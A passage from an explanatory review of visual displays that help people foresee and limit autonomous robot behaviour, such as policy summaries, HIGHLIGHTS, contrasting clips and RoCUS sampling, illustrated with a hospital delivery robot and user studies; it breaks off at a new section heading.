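# Visual displays for understanding and limiting what an autonomous robot does across many situations

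## What a user has to foresee and what a user can limit

An autonomous robot chooses its next action from what its sensors register, without a person steering it. These robots move goods through warehouses, hospitals and city streets, work next to people in factories, and help in some homes. The person responsible for each robot has to foresee what it will do in conditions it has not yet met and decide what it must never do. Designers have built many visual displays to help with this, including selected recordings, maps of behaviour, no-go zones drawn over the real floor, and supervision screens. A delivery robot in a hospital corridor illustrates a few easily missed distinctions that determine what such a display has to convey.

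A hospital robot collects a blood sample on a ward and takes it along the corridor and down in a lift to the laboratory. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated robots like this on 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg, about 360 on an average day. They assumed the robot drives at 54 metres a minute, compared with 72 for a porter on foot. It shares four lift cars with everyone else and goes to recharge when its battery falls below 25%. People have to load the robot, receive the item at the other end, and clean the robot after it carries a specimen.

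The corridor also changes. In *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), a design study of healthcare robots, participants recalled that aisles narrow when gurneys line the halls, and nurses walk sideways to get past. One participant pointed out that her facility has wet shower areas.

### Policies, situations and runs

A robot's policy is the rule, programmed or learned, that it uses to pick its next action from what it senses. A situation is one set of conditions the robot may meet. One situation might combine a particular corridor, two gurneys on the left, a wet floor, a full drawer and a visitor approaching with a phone in hand. A run is one execution of the policy in one situation, on the real floor or in a simulator, together with the motion it produces. A behaviour measure is a number computed from a run, such as the closest distance to a person, the top speed or the minutes taken to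 reach the laboratory.

Engineers usually judge a policy by an average over runs. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the standard form:

$$J(\pi) = E_{\pi,D}[G(\tau)]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ a run, $G(\tau)$ the score of that run, and $D$ the distribution from which the starting conditions come. Because the formula gives an average, it can hide a rare bad run. A set of runs with a mean closest distance of 1.2 metres can still include a collision in one run out of a hundred. The result also holds only for $D$, so a user can't assume that a score from night deliveries applies to visiting hours, when the starting conditions come from a different distribution.

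### Why a few runs say little

Suppose the head of hospital transport watches 20 deliveries and all 20 succeed. A robot with a true success rate of $p$ has a $p^{20}$ chance of doing this. That chance falls to 2.5% when $p$ is 0.832, which is about one failure in six deliveries. A robot that fails one delivery in twenty would still succeed in all 20 more than a third of the time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same 83.2% as the lower end of the 95% interval, and estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes roughly 356 independent trials per policy. With ten trials, according to the simulation benchmark *RoboLab* (2026), the uncertainty near a 50% success rate is about 30 percentage points either way.

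These figures are optimistic because they assume independent runs drawn from the mix of situations the robot will face. Twenty deliveries on one quiet morning are closer to a single situation watched twenty times. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, says that for objects a hand has never gripped, the number of objects tried is what counts, not the number of attempts. The same reasoning applies to corridors. Six conditions with three levels each (width, floor, load, lighting, crowding, battery) make 729 situations, too many for a person to watch. Guessing what the robot will do in the situations between those watched is also risky, since a policy can pass a gurney smoothly at one gap width and turn back when the gap is five centimetres narrower.

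*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) warns that results from one hospital do not transfer directly to another that lacks a comparable workflow. They may not even transfer between units of the same hospital. In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) found that one hospital unit welcomed an autonomous delivery robot while another resented it, depending on the staff's workload and how often the robot interrupted them. The obvious behaviour measures, top speed and delivery time, would not have shown this difference.

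### Limits and weights

A limit, which engineers also call a constraint, is a condition that the user sets and the robot's behaviour must satisfy. The limits people want to set on a mobile robot fall into a few kinds.

| Kind of limit | Example for the hospital robot | What to read off a run |
|---|---|---|
| Places | No entry to the shower rooms | The path |
| Speeds and forces | At most 0.5 metres a second beside beds | Top speed, peak contact force |
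| Distances | At least 0.8 metres from anyone walking | Closest approach |
| Order of actions | Cleaning after a specimen, before the next load | The sequence of events |
| Resource use | No new delivery below 25% battery | Battery level at each start |
| Degree of independence | No opening of the drawer until a nurse confirms | Which steps had a person's consent |

A robot can break a speed limit at a single moment, but a wrong order of actions becomes apparent only over time, so a still picture cannot show it. The user also has to decide whether a limit must hold in every run or may be broken in up to a stated share of them.

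Every limit also depends on assumptions about the robot's surroundings. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), a research roadmap, gives the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Software that tries to build a controller automatically from this requirement reports that no controller can satisfy it, because the requirement doesn't rule out a wall that moves and hits the robot. The problem becomes solvable once an engineer adds that walls stand still, which a human colleague would have assumed without noticing.

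A weight, by contrast, is a number that sets how much one goal counts against another. If lateness and closeness to people both carry weights, enough lateness will outweigh any amount of closeness. Knox and colleagues found serious failures of this kind in published scoring rules for self-driving cars trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as high a score as it can. Nine of the rules allowed a comparison between a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American teenager. Presumably no designer wanted this; the collision penalty was too small compared with everything else in the sum.

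The natural reply is to raise the penalty, and often that will do. But there are cases where no penalty works. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, contains a small example that translates easily to the corridor. Let $x$, between 0 and $\pi/2$, be a speed setting, let $\cos x$ stand for delay and $\sin x$ for risk, and suppose the user will accept a risk of at most 0.3. The best permitted setting is the fastest one that keeps to the limit, $x = \arcsin 0.3$. Now replace the limit by a weight $c$ and minimise

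$$\cos x + c\,\sin x$$

This curve bulges upward between its two ends, so its lowest point is always at one of them. The robot goes at full speed, with a risk of 1, when $c$ is below 1 and stands still when $c$ is above 1, so no value of $c$ yields a risk of 0.3. For trade-offs where the curve bends the other way, a suitable weight does exist, but the user would still have to find it, and the same weight might not produce the same risk in a narrower corridor.

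Weights suit cases where people are willing to trade one thing for another, such as minutes for battery charge. Limits have a different drawback, which is that they can leave a robot stuck waiting. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe an automated vehicle in a market square where people wander across the road. The safest course is to wait until the way is completely clear, which may take all day. A hospital robot that must keep 0.8 metres from everyone may get stuck too when gurneys line the hall.

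### When the robot changes its own behaviour

So far, this section has covered robots whose policy stays fixed. An adaptation is a change the robot makes to its own policy or settings after it has gone into service. For example, a robot adapts if it finds the corridor empty on forty nights in a row and then raises its own night-time speed. Slowing down whenever people are near is not an adaptation, because the robot is still following the same policy.

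Researchers in the field use "adaptation" more loosely. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes customisation, where the user sets the robot's parameters, from adaptation, where the robot responds to its context, and from personalisation, where the robot learns about one person and adjusts to them over time. Its definition of adaptation includes a robot that lowers its voice in a noisy room, which a fixed policy could do. Personalisation, as the paper defines it, nearly always changes the robot's policy, often without direct input from the person concerned.

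Abeywickrama and colleagues use the term "evolving functionality" for a system's ability to adapt and change in function over time. Such changes are a problem for most conventional processes, which, they observe, assume that engineers can define requirements completely and precisely before a system starts work. Industry standards also proceed from requirements through design, implementation and testing to deployment. In their roadmap, they review standards and regulations for uncrewed aircraft and find none that covers the machine-learning controllers researchers are now developing for them. They propose assurance that continues while the system runs. The 20 deliveries observed in March were runs of the March policy, so once the robot adapts, the person responsible cannot treat them as evidence about the current robot unless someone can show which behaviour stayed the same. Comparing the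 old and new program line by line will not show this, so Abeywickrama and colleagues call for ways to present differences in meaning and their effect on the whole system.

*Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) sorts the conditions that call for a robot to adapt into six categories: knowledge, perception, actuation, system, mission and environment. For example, a map that shows a free corridor where the sensors register an obstacle falls under knowledge. The 46 practitioners surveyed for the paper rated all six categories as relevant, with averages between 3.96 and 4.28 on a five-point scale. However, one respondent reported that in practice, industry typically shuts the robot down and restarts it when something changes, because of safety concerns.

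An adaptation bound is a middle option between a frozen policy and free self-modification, limiting how far a robot's changes may go without a person's approval. The hospital might let its robot lower its speed freely and raise it by at most a tenth, but not change the distance it keeps from people. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require something similar of machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, whether the machine or an operator makes them, including while the machine is learning. The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the text does not explicitly define self-evolving behaviour in technical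 terms, so manufacturers cannot yet be sure which machines it covers. Engineers have methods for checking a change before it takes effect, but a person still has to set the bound.

### Predicting, limiting and checking

Foreseeing what a robot will do and setting a limit on it are separate tasks, and a user who can do one may not be able to do the other. A nurse may know that the robot will stop in the doorway at shift change but have no way to forbid it. An engineer can enter a minimum distance in seconds without foreseeing that it will keep the robot standing in the lift lobby throughout visiting hours.

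Researchers also have to test the two tasks differently. They can check a prediction by running the robot, but to check a limit they need to know what the user meant, because a good limit rules out unwanted runs without ruling out acceptable ones. Neither test measures oversight, which means noticing, preventing or correcting unwanted behaviour while leaving acceptable behaviour alone. A person who likes or trusts the robot may be poor at all of these.

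A stated limit can differ from the intended one, so two kinds of check are necessary. Verification is checking that the robot meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do, and software can do much of this. Validation is checking that the specified behaviour is the intended one, which a person must do. No proof can replace validation, because a proof takes the specification as given.

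In a simulation by Siwek and Świetlicka, a dispatcher decided which requests should go to robots to keep lateness down, and it forecast how much help each robot would need from staff. Lateness fell compared with a version that ignored this help. But 46% of the robot missions started when every porter was busy, against 18% when the simulation assigned the same share of requests to robots at random. The specification did not mention interrupting busy people, and someone who checked only the lateness figures would have approved this dispatcher. When Siwek and Świetlicka added a rule that sent a robot only if idle staff could serve it, calls to staff halved and lateness fell further, mostly because fewer robots went out.

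Designers often validate a robot by watching it and adjusting it, but this has the same weakness as any small sample. Knox and colleagues obtained descriptions of the design process for eight driving publications. In all eight, the scoring rule was tuned by trial and error until the trained car behaved satisfactorily. How such tuning affects behavior in situations outside the test remains unknown.

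### Who the users are

Engineers have the most tools for foreseeing and limiting what a robot does, but they often know little of the place where it works. They can run a policy thousands of times in simulation, read its code and state a limit as a formula. At the hospitals described in the Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals*, the maker of the TUG delivery robots does the mapping and programming before the robots go live, then monitors them remotely. Unless somebody asks the hospital staff, the settings won't reflect what they know about shift changes and parked gurneys.

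A fleet supervisor watches many robots from a distance, so they have a great deal to predict and need early warning when a robot is about to go wrong. The Machinery Regulation defines a supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery and allows the remote supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state, so the supervisor can set very little during operation.

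A shop-floor worker beside a moving robot most needs to foresee what it will do in the next few seconds. Nurses on a ward are in much the same position, but they are also responsible for patients. In studies that Siwek and Świetlicka review, caregivers were willing to give robots a lot of autonomy for suitable tasks, but expected to be involved at various points so that they kept responsibility for care.

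A resident of a private home or care home sees the robot in the same few situations every day, and can judge better than anyone whether its behaviour in them is acceptable. Residents want concrete limits, such as no robot in the bedroom at night. Andriella and colleagues caution that leaving configuration to users takes effort and training time, and puts those without the expertise, time or confidence at a disadvantage. These users may be left with the factory settings if the display is suited to an engineer's formula.

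A robot also affects people who don't use it. The field study *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) followed delivery robots through crowded streets and found that pedestrians consistently had to give way, while the robots rarely moved first to avoid them. The pedestrians couldn't change the robots' settings, so their protection depended on limits chosen by the company that ran the robots.

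## Choosing which example runs to show

Suppose the head of hospital transport has time to watch ten clips of the delivery robot before it starts work. A simulator can produce thousands of runs overnight, most of them uneventful drives along a corridor, so someone has to choose which ten to show. A policy summary is a small set of runs, or of moments from runs, that represents all the others. The easiest way to make one is to take the first few minutes of operation or pick clips at random. Both methods mostly show what the robot does most of the time, which for a self-driving car could be an hour stuck in traffic, as Amir and Amir point out in *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018).

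### Moments when the action matters

HIGHLIGHTS is a program that picks out moments when a wrong action would be costly. It works on states. A state is everything the policy takes into account at one instant, such as the robot's position, its speed and the people nearby. Robots that learn by reinforcement learning often also learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$, which estimates the total score to come if the robot takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst of these values:

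$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program ran 50 simulations, computed the importance $I(s)$ of the state at every step, and kept a list of five clips. Whenever a new state was more important than the least important one on the list, its clip replaced that state's clip. Each clip covered 40 consecutive states, ten of them after the important one, so that a viewer could see what led up to the choice and what followed.

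The most important moments in a task often resemble each other, so five such clips can be nearly identical. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list and replaces that one if the new state is more important. This lets a less important but unusual moment stay on the list.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, start from a similar idea. Their critical states are those in which only a few of the possible actions will do. One of their definitions compares the best action with the average over all actions in the set $A$, and counts the state as critical if the difference exceeds a threshold $t$:

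$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a} Q(s,a) > t$$

Huang and colleagues' other definition of a critical state uses the policy's entropy instead of values. For a policy that chooses its actions partly at random, entropy measures how evenly it spreads its choices in a given state, and low entropy marks the state as critical. This works only if training has rewarded the robot for acting randomly wherever the action makes little difference. Otherwise, the policy may strongly favor one action in every state, making every state look critical. Huang and colleagues found the definition based on values more reliable in practice.

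*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) uses a third measure, the gap in value between the best action and the second best. The table applies all three measures to the hospital robot, with invented values for three actions.

| State | Stop | Slow down | Carry on | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
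| Visitor steps out just ahead | 9.0 | 4.0 | −20 | 29 | 11.3 | 5.0 |
| Visitor steps out further off | 9.0 | 8.9 | −20 | 29 | 9.7 | 0.1 |

The gap to the second-best action makes the distant visitor look as unimportant as an empty corridor, because the robot has two good options when the visitor is far away, even though carrying on would end in a collision. The gap to the worst action can make an unimportant moment look important because, as Amir and Amir acknowledge, it depends on actions no sensible robot would consider. If this robot could also swerve into the wall, at a value of −20, the empty corridor would score 29.8, the highest score in the table.

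A more serious weakness for safety is that all of these measures use values or probabilities that come from the robot itself. If training never included a wet floor, the robot may assign about the same value to braking early and braking late on one. The gap is then small, so the program leaves out the clip the hospital needs. Amir and Amir expect poorly trained agents to overlook states that people would consider important, and suggest combining the values of several agents.

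### What viewers did with important moments

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on 40 people, using three programs that play a version of Pac-Man. The programs had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched clips of two programs at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. The odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips, though the second difference was significant only for the pair trained on 400 and 2,000 games. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV were about five times those with random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also beat plain HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair, the two weaker programs.

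Participants' confidence did not follow their accuracy. On the pair where HIGHLIGHTS clearly outperformed random clips, they were no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with the random clips. Amir and Amir attribute this to people not knowing what a short summary left out. If so, supervisors can't reliably tell whether they have seen enough.

Huang and colleagues studied a task closer to overseeing a robot than picking the better of two game players. They asked people when they would take control of a simulated car. They trained two policies to steer the car along a highway, one for 10,000 iterations and one for 3,000. The policies had similar average crash rates, one per 700 time steps and one per 640, but the less-trained policy failed in a few simple traffic scenes that the other handled. To summarize each policy, the researchers collected 10,000 time steps from it, took the most critical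 tenth, sorted these into ten groups of similar states and showed the most critical state from each group. Some of the 60 participants saw these summaries, while others saw a minute of ordinary driving or a set of random states. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine still traffic scenes, seven of them critical.

Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. They also trusted the worse policy less, but that difference was not significant. This is good evidence that a summary can reveal a difference that an average hides. However, they were also less inclined than the other participants to take control from either policy. The worse policy failed in at least two of the seven critical scenes, and being less willing to intervene in those scenes is over-reliance.

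An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests why this may happen. They showed 72 people hand-made sets of critical states from the game Pong, each with at most one error. When a set included a wrong action, participants trusted the program less on all three rating scales. When a set omitted a state it should have included, the ratings did not fall significantly, though participants leaned slightly towards taking control more often. Wrong actions are presumably much easier to notice than missing states, and blind spots in the robot's own values lead to missing states. Almost half of the people who had seen the program act correctly in similar states still said they would take control. Oversight includes leaving acceptable behaviour alone, so these unnecessary interventions also count against the display.

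### Examples that a viewer can generalise from

Another way to choose examples starts from the viewer. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, look for the examples from which a viewer could best work out the rest of the policy. Let $T$ be a set of $k$ examples, each consisting of a state and the action taken in it. Let $M$ be a model of how the viewer generalises, and $\hat\pi(T,M)$ the policy that such a viewer would reconstruct. The best summary is the one that makes this reconstruction most similar to the real policy $\pi$:

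$$\max_{T}\ \rho\big(\hat\pi(T,M),\,\pi\big)\quad\text{with } |T|=k$$

Here $\rho$ measures the similarity, for example as the share of unseen states in which the viewer would predict the right action.

The choice of runs depends on $M$, for which Lage and colleagues compare two candidates. Under inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer infers the robot's goal and predicts whatever action would serve it. Someone who twice sees the robot take the long way round a busy ward may conclude that it avoids crowds, and expect it to detour around a busy canteen too. Under imitation learning, the viewer recalls the most similar example and expects the same action again, without inferring a goal.

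These two viewers need different summaries. For a viewer who infers goals, each of the robot's choices rules out all goals under which another action would have been better, so the program picks the runs that together rule out the most goals. For a viewer who copies, the program keeps adding the example that most reduces the number of wrong predictions in the states not shown. In computer simulations, the reconstruction was usually best when the summary was made for the kind of viewer using it, and often much worse when it was made for the other kind.

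Lage and colleagues then showed summaries to 147 people and asked each to predict nine further actions. One task was a simulated course of HIV treatment with the names of the disease and drugs disguised. In this task, 78% of participants described looking for similar cases, and only one described inferring a goal. Participants predicted 45% of actions correctly with the summary made for copying and 33% with the one made for inferring a goal, where guessing would give 25%. In the other task, a program moved over a grid of coloured tiles. More people described inferring a goal (27%) than copying (15%), though many descriptions were too vague to classify. The type of summary made almost no difference, with 38% of predictions correct for one and 37% for the other, where guessing would give 20%. Participants who described inferring a goal predicted 66% of actions correctly, compared with 27% for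 those who described copying. But participants chose their own method, and those who inferred a goal may simply have thought harder about the task.

This study directly tests how well people can predict what a program will do. Even with the better summary, people got more than half of the predictions wrong, while the computer models with matching summaries got between 67% and 100% right on the same questions. People did badly partly because they attended to the wrong things. In the grid task, some decided that the program was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only the colours mattered. Hospital staff could make a similar mistake by thinking the robot was avoiding a particular nurse when it was avoiding the trolley the nurse usually pushes.

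If viewers differ, a display could adjust to each of them. In a workshop volume that Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025) edited, *ToM4AI 2025*, Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein propose a program that keeps an estimate of what the viewer currently believes about the robot's goals. It scores each possible example by

$$\frac{P(a\mid s,R^*)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(a\mid s,R_i)}$$

where $R^*$ stands for the robot's real goals and $R_1,\dots,R_n$ are goals that the viewer might still think it has. If the robot's real goals make a detour 90% likely, and the viewer's guesses put it at 30% on average, the example scores 3. A high score thus goes to actions that are typical of the robot but would surprise this viewer. So far the three researchers have tried the method in a small grid with three goals, and they leave tests with people for later.

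### Two robots in the same situation

Separate summaries of two delivery robots may not help a hospital choose between them, because competent robots will often do the same thing in the moments that matter most, such as stopping for a visitor. Amitai and Amir therefore built DISAGREEMENTS, a program that looks for states in which two agents choose different actions. It runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would have done. Where they differ, it lets the second agent act for a few steps, records both paths, and returns the second agent to the first one's path. The agents then swap roles, because the agent in the lead determines which states come up.

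Many disagreements don't matter, since two cars may overtake on different sides and end up in the same lane. The program therefore puts both agents' values on a common scale, adds them to score the end of each path, and ranks disagreements by the difference between the two scores. Amitai and Amir tested this method with 74 people and three agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the others 50,000 and 55,000, yet people who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled to identify the better player. Those who saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs of agents.

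A mobile robot can vary its speed and direction continuously, so two policies will disagree slightly in almost every state. Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023) therefore compare whole runs in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*. They simulated a robot crossing a crowd of ten people and had a search program control the crowd. Each pair of robots faced the same crowd movements. The program tried sequences of movements, scored them by how much the robots' actions differed during the run and how far apart the robots were at the end, and returned to the promising ones.

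Du and colleagues then had 40 people compare three robots, all running one learning policy saved at successive stages of training. Participants identified the better robot in 114 of 120 judgements (95%) with the contrasting clips and in 65 of 120 (54%) with clips of randomly generated crowds, where guessing would be right half the time. Ranking all three robots was harder. Participants got 26 of 40 rankings right (65%) with the contrasting clips and 12 of 40 (30%) with the random crowds. Guessing would be right one time in six. The contrasting clips' advantage in perceived ease came from comparisons of the two better robots, which about 80% of participants found easy to tell apart in those clips, against 35% with random crowds.

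These are the largest effects in this literature, but participants only had to judge which robot was better. They didn't have to predict what either robot would do next or say when they would stop it. The search also didn't account for how likely each situation was, so a contrasting clip may show a very rare kind of crowd. If one robot handles that crowd better but the other handles ordinary conditions better, viewers could choose the wrong robot.

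Contrasting clips may be most useful for comparing a robot before and after an adaptation. A hospital manager could watch only the situations where the new policy acts differently from the old one, instead of watching a full new set of clips. The three saved copies in the crowd study are close to this case, but each later copy was better overall, whereas a real adaptation may improve the robot's behavior in some situations and worsen it in others.

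### RoCUS: situations that are both likely and telling

So far, the program has chosen which runs to show. But the hospital may have its own question, such as when the robot passes very close to people. RoCUS, short for Robot Controller Understanding via Sampling, is a method for answering such questions. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car meant for New York City. A test that looks for the worst possible swerve may find one where the car is travelling at 60 miles an hour and meets a farm animal on the road. The tester would learn more from a smaller swerve at city speed, when a pedestrian steps towards the car.

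The user must supply a distribution $p(t)$ over situations $t$, a behaviour measure $b(\tau,t)$ for the run $\tau$ that the robot produces in situation $t$, and a target $b^*$ for that measure. The distribution gives how likely each combination of, for example, corridor width, gurneys and visitors is in the place where the robot will work. Zhou and colleagues provide several behaviour measures, including path length, jerkiness, distance from obstacles, speed near obstacles and how easily an onlooker could guess where the robot is heading.

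In what Zhou and colleagues call matching mode, the user wants runs whose measure is close to the target, such as deliveries that take ten minutes. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a situation and run, given that the measure hits the target exactly:

$$p(t,\tau\mid b=b^*)\ \propto\ p(b=b^*\mid t,\tau)\;p(\tau\mid t)\;p(t)$$

This formula is of little use as it stands, because almost no delivery takes exactly ten minutes. The probability is zero nearly everywhere, and a search has nothing to tell it whether it is getting warmer. RoCUS therefore treats the measurement as slightly noisy, with a bell-shaped error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and requires only that the noisy reading $\hat b$ equals the target:

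$$p(t,\tau\mid \hat b=b^*)\ \propto\ \exp\!\left(-\frac{(b(\tau,t)-b^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)p(\tau\mid t)\;p(t)$$

With a target of ten minutes, this relaxed posterior gives an eleven-minute delivery some weight and a thirty-minute delivery almost none. The parameter $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls off, but few users would know how to choose it. They instead set a share $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the program picks $\sigma$ so that this share of ordinary runs falls within $\sqrt{3}\,\sigma$ of the target. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the result is roughly like drawing from the 5% of ordinary runs closest to ten minutes, and it stays the same if the user measures in seconds.

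Maximal mode is for questions without a natural target, such as when the robot moves most jerkily. The program expresses each value as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, $b_0$, and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b_0}}$$

It then aims for $\beta = 1$ in the same way as before. To find the smallest values, such as the closest passes, the user reverses the sign of the measure.

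There are far too many situations to try them all, so RoCUS draws samples by the Metropolis-Hastings method, a standard procedure from statistics. For a robot that always acts the same way in the same situation, it goes as follows:

1. Start with a random situation, run the robot in it, and compute the right-hand side of the relaxed formula.
2. Change the situation a little, for example by shifting a gurney, and do the same again.
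3. Divide the new result by the old one. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the new situation. If it is smaller, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay.
4. Record the current situation, whether or not it has changed, and go back to step 2.

The rule needs a small correction if a change in one direction is more likely than its reverse. If the robot acts partly at random, the program also varies the random numbers the robot uses to make its choices. Zhou and colleagues recorded 10,000 samples each time and discarded the first 5,000, which might still reflect the arbitrary starting point. This took one to three hours on a consumer computer.

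The division in step 3 balances how common a situation is against how well its run fits the target. Suppose shifting the gurney produces a run that fits the target three times as well, but the new arrangement is only half as common. The ratio is 1.5, so the search moves there. If the arrangement were a tenth as common, the ratio would be 0.3 and the search would move there three times in ten. Rare situations can still appear among the samples, but only if their runs fit the target well enough to make up for their rarity.

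A simpler alternative is to run the robot in many random situations and keep the runs that fit best. When Zhou and colleagues tried this, the result depended heavily on the number of runs. The pattern they were looking for did not emerge when there were too few, and when there were too many, the runs they kept were all close to the extreme and resembled each other. This method also discards every run below the cut-off, including those that narrowly miss it.

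### What RoCUS revealed about navigation

Zhou and colleagues applied RoCUS to a simulated robot that crosses an arena diagonally between irregular obstacles. They looked for situations in which the robot stayed close to the straight diagonal. They plotted the sampled paths over ordinary ones, next to a map of where obstacles were more or less common than usual.

The researchers compared three controllers. One, a neural network trained to copy example paths, passed obstacles mostly on the left. Nothing in its design favoured a side, and the pattern persisted when the researchers restarted the search many times, so they attribute it to chance imbalances in the examples or the training. The network also steered close to obstacles because the researchers had smoothed its example paths until they ran tightly around every corner. On a real robot with slightly imprecise wheels, steering this close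 could cause scrapes.

Another controller used a formula that bends a straight course around obstacles. Its straightest paths tended to occur when obstacles stood at both ends of a clear diagonal corridor. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the formula's known tendency to keep steering the robot around an obstacle after the robot has passed it. The third controller, a planner that builds paths from random branches, showed nothing unexpected.

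A success rate would not have revealed these findings, which can also lead to repairs. In another experiment, a robot arm using a version of the bending formula had to reach under a divided table, and it reached its target less than 15% of the time. When the researchers sampled its most successful runs, every target was on the left, because the arm's elbow or forearm could catch on the divider when it reached to the right. Widening the safety margin around the divider greatly improved the success rate and removed the imbalance between left and right.

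RoCUS needs only the runs, not values from inside the policy, so it does not miss situations because of the robot's own blind spots, as HIGHLIGHTS can. It works equally well on a hand-programmed planner and on a network trained to copy demonstrations, as many general-purpose robot policies are. For a robot that can do hundreds of tasks, though, the user would need a distribution over tasks as well as surroundings. RoCUS will never sample a situation that the user leaves out of the distribution.

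Only the researchers who had built the controllers interpreted the plots. Zhou and colleagues ran no user study and left the design of an interface for people who don't program to future work. It is still unknown whether a head of transport would notice the bias to the left or know what to do about it.

### How often does it happen?

The main objection to choosing telling moments is that viewers may take them as typical, though by design they are not. Five clips of near misses could come from a robot that has a near miss on every trip or from one that had five in a year. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem. They report that participants sometimes justified a choice by a single event, and they recommend that a summary also convey how likely its states are.

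The Frogger experiment seems to include an example of this. Participants who saw separate summaries often thought the best program was indecisive, which Amitai and Amir attribute to one clip of the frog hopping back and forth between logs. A similar problem arose in a second experiment, in which 45 people judged the driving styles of simulated cars. The summary of a car trained to keep its distance happened to show it only in the bottom lane, and many viewers seem to have concluded that it preferred that lane. Disagreement clips can also mislead. In some, a car that was supposed to favour a clear lane had no traffic ahead and drove fast, which may have made it look careless about distance.

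Random clips and ordinary footage can also mislead viewers. An event that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of appearing in five random clips, so most viewers would conclude that it never happens. In the Pac-Man experiment, clips from the start of play made the best program look so bad that people often preferred the worst one, perhaps because the best program took more risks early on. In the highway experiment, people who had seen random states rated the better and worse policies about the same.

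A percentage alone has the opposite gap, since it shows how often something goes wrong but not where. One group in the Pong experiment learned only that the program won 95% of its games. In the two critical states, they tended to take control more often than people who had seen correct critical states, perhaps because they didn't know which situations led to the losses.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) describes a display for teams of robots in which each robot follows its own policy. The display summarises 100 simulated runs by showing the three most frequent plans, each labelled with how often it occurred. For each plan, it lists which robot does which task and which tasks must come before others. The comparison display gave each robot its own flowchart, with that robot's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted.

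Separate flowcharts can mislead even when every number in them is right. For example, two hospital robots might each go to the pharmacy first on 60% of shifts. A viewer who reads the charts side by side will expect to find both there. But if the robots usually divide the work, both may go there first on only 20% of shifts, and each may go there first without the other on 40%.

Twenty people used both displays and answered six questions with each, about who could do a task, who was most likely to do it and what had to happen first. They got 4.25 right on average with the team summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts, a significant difference. Of seven ratings, including understanding, satisfaction and trust, only completeness was significantly higher for the team summary, so a designer who relied on people's opinions would have missed most of the benefit. The study doesn't isolate the effect of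 the frequency labels, because the displays also differed in layout and in how they presented cooperation. Three plans also won't always be enough. In a larger simulation with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so the top three would have covered 3% of them.

RoCUS only partly answers the objection. Its samples favour common situations and show which situations go with a behaviour, but they don't show how often the behaviour occurs. The share $\alpha$ can even hide that frequency. If the user asks for the closest passes with $\alpha$ at 0.05, the program returns roughly the closest 5% of runs, whether the robot brushes past people or never comes within two metres of anyone. A viewer who doesn't check the distances could mistake a cautious robot for a reckless one.

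The display doesn't show how often the robot comes closer than 0.8 metres, but adding this number would take almost no extra work. To set $\sigma$, the program already has to run the robot in ordinary situations and record the behaviour measure. It could calculate the frequency from the same runs and show it beside the clips, for example as 3 runs in 1,000. Like any average over runs, the figure would hold only for the distribution of situations that the user supplied, and it would depend on how faithfully the simulator reproduces the corridor.

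## Mapping behaviour over a range of conditions

A behaviour map is a plot that shows where a robot's behaviour changes. Its axes are conditions or settings, such as corridor width and number of people, and its colour shows a measure of behaviour, such as the robot's closest distance to a person. Someone who wants to keep the robot out of narrow corridors can use such a map to find out how narrow is too narrow, and whether the answer is different on a wet floor. Where the colour changes abruptly, the user can set a limit on the safe side of the edge. Example clips don't show where these changes happen, even when each clip is labelled with how often the behaviour occurs.

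### Attainment regions

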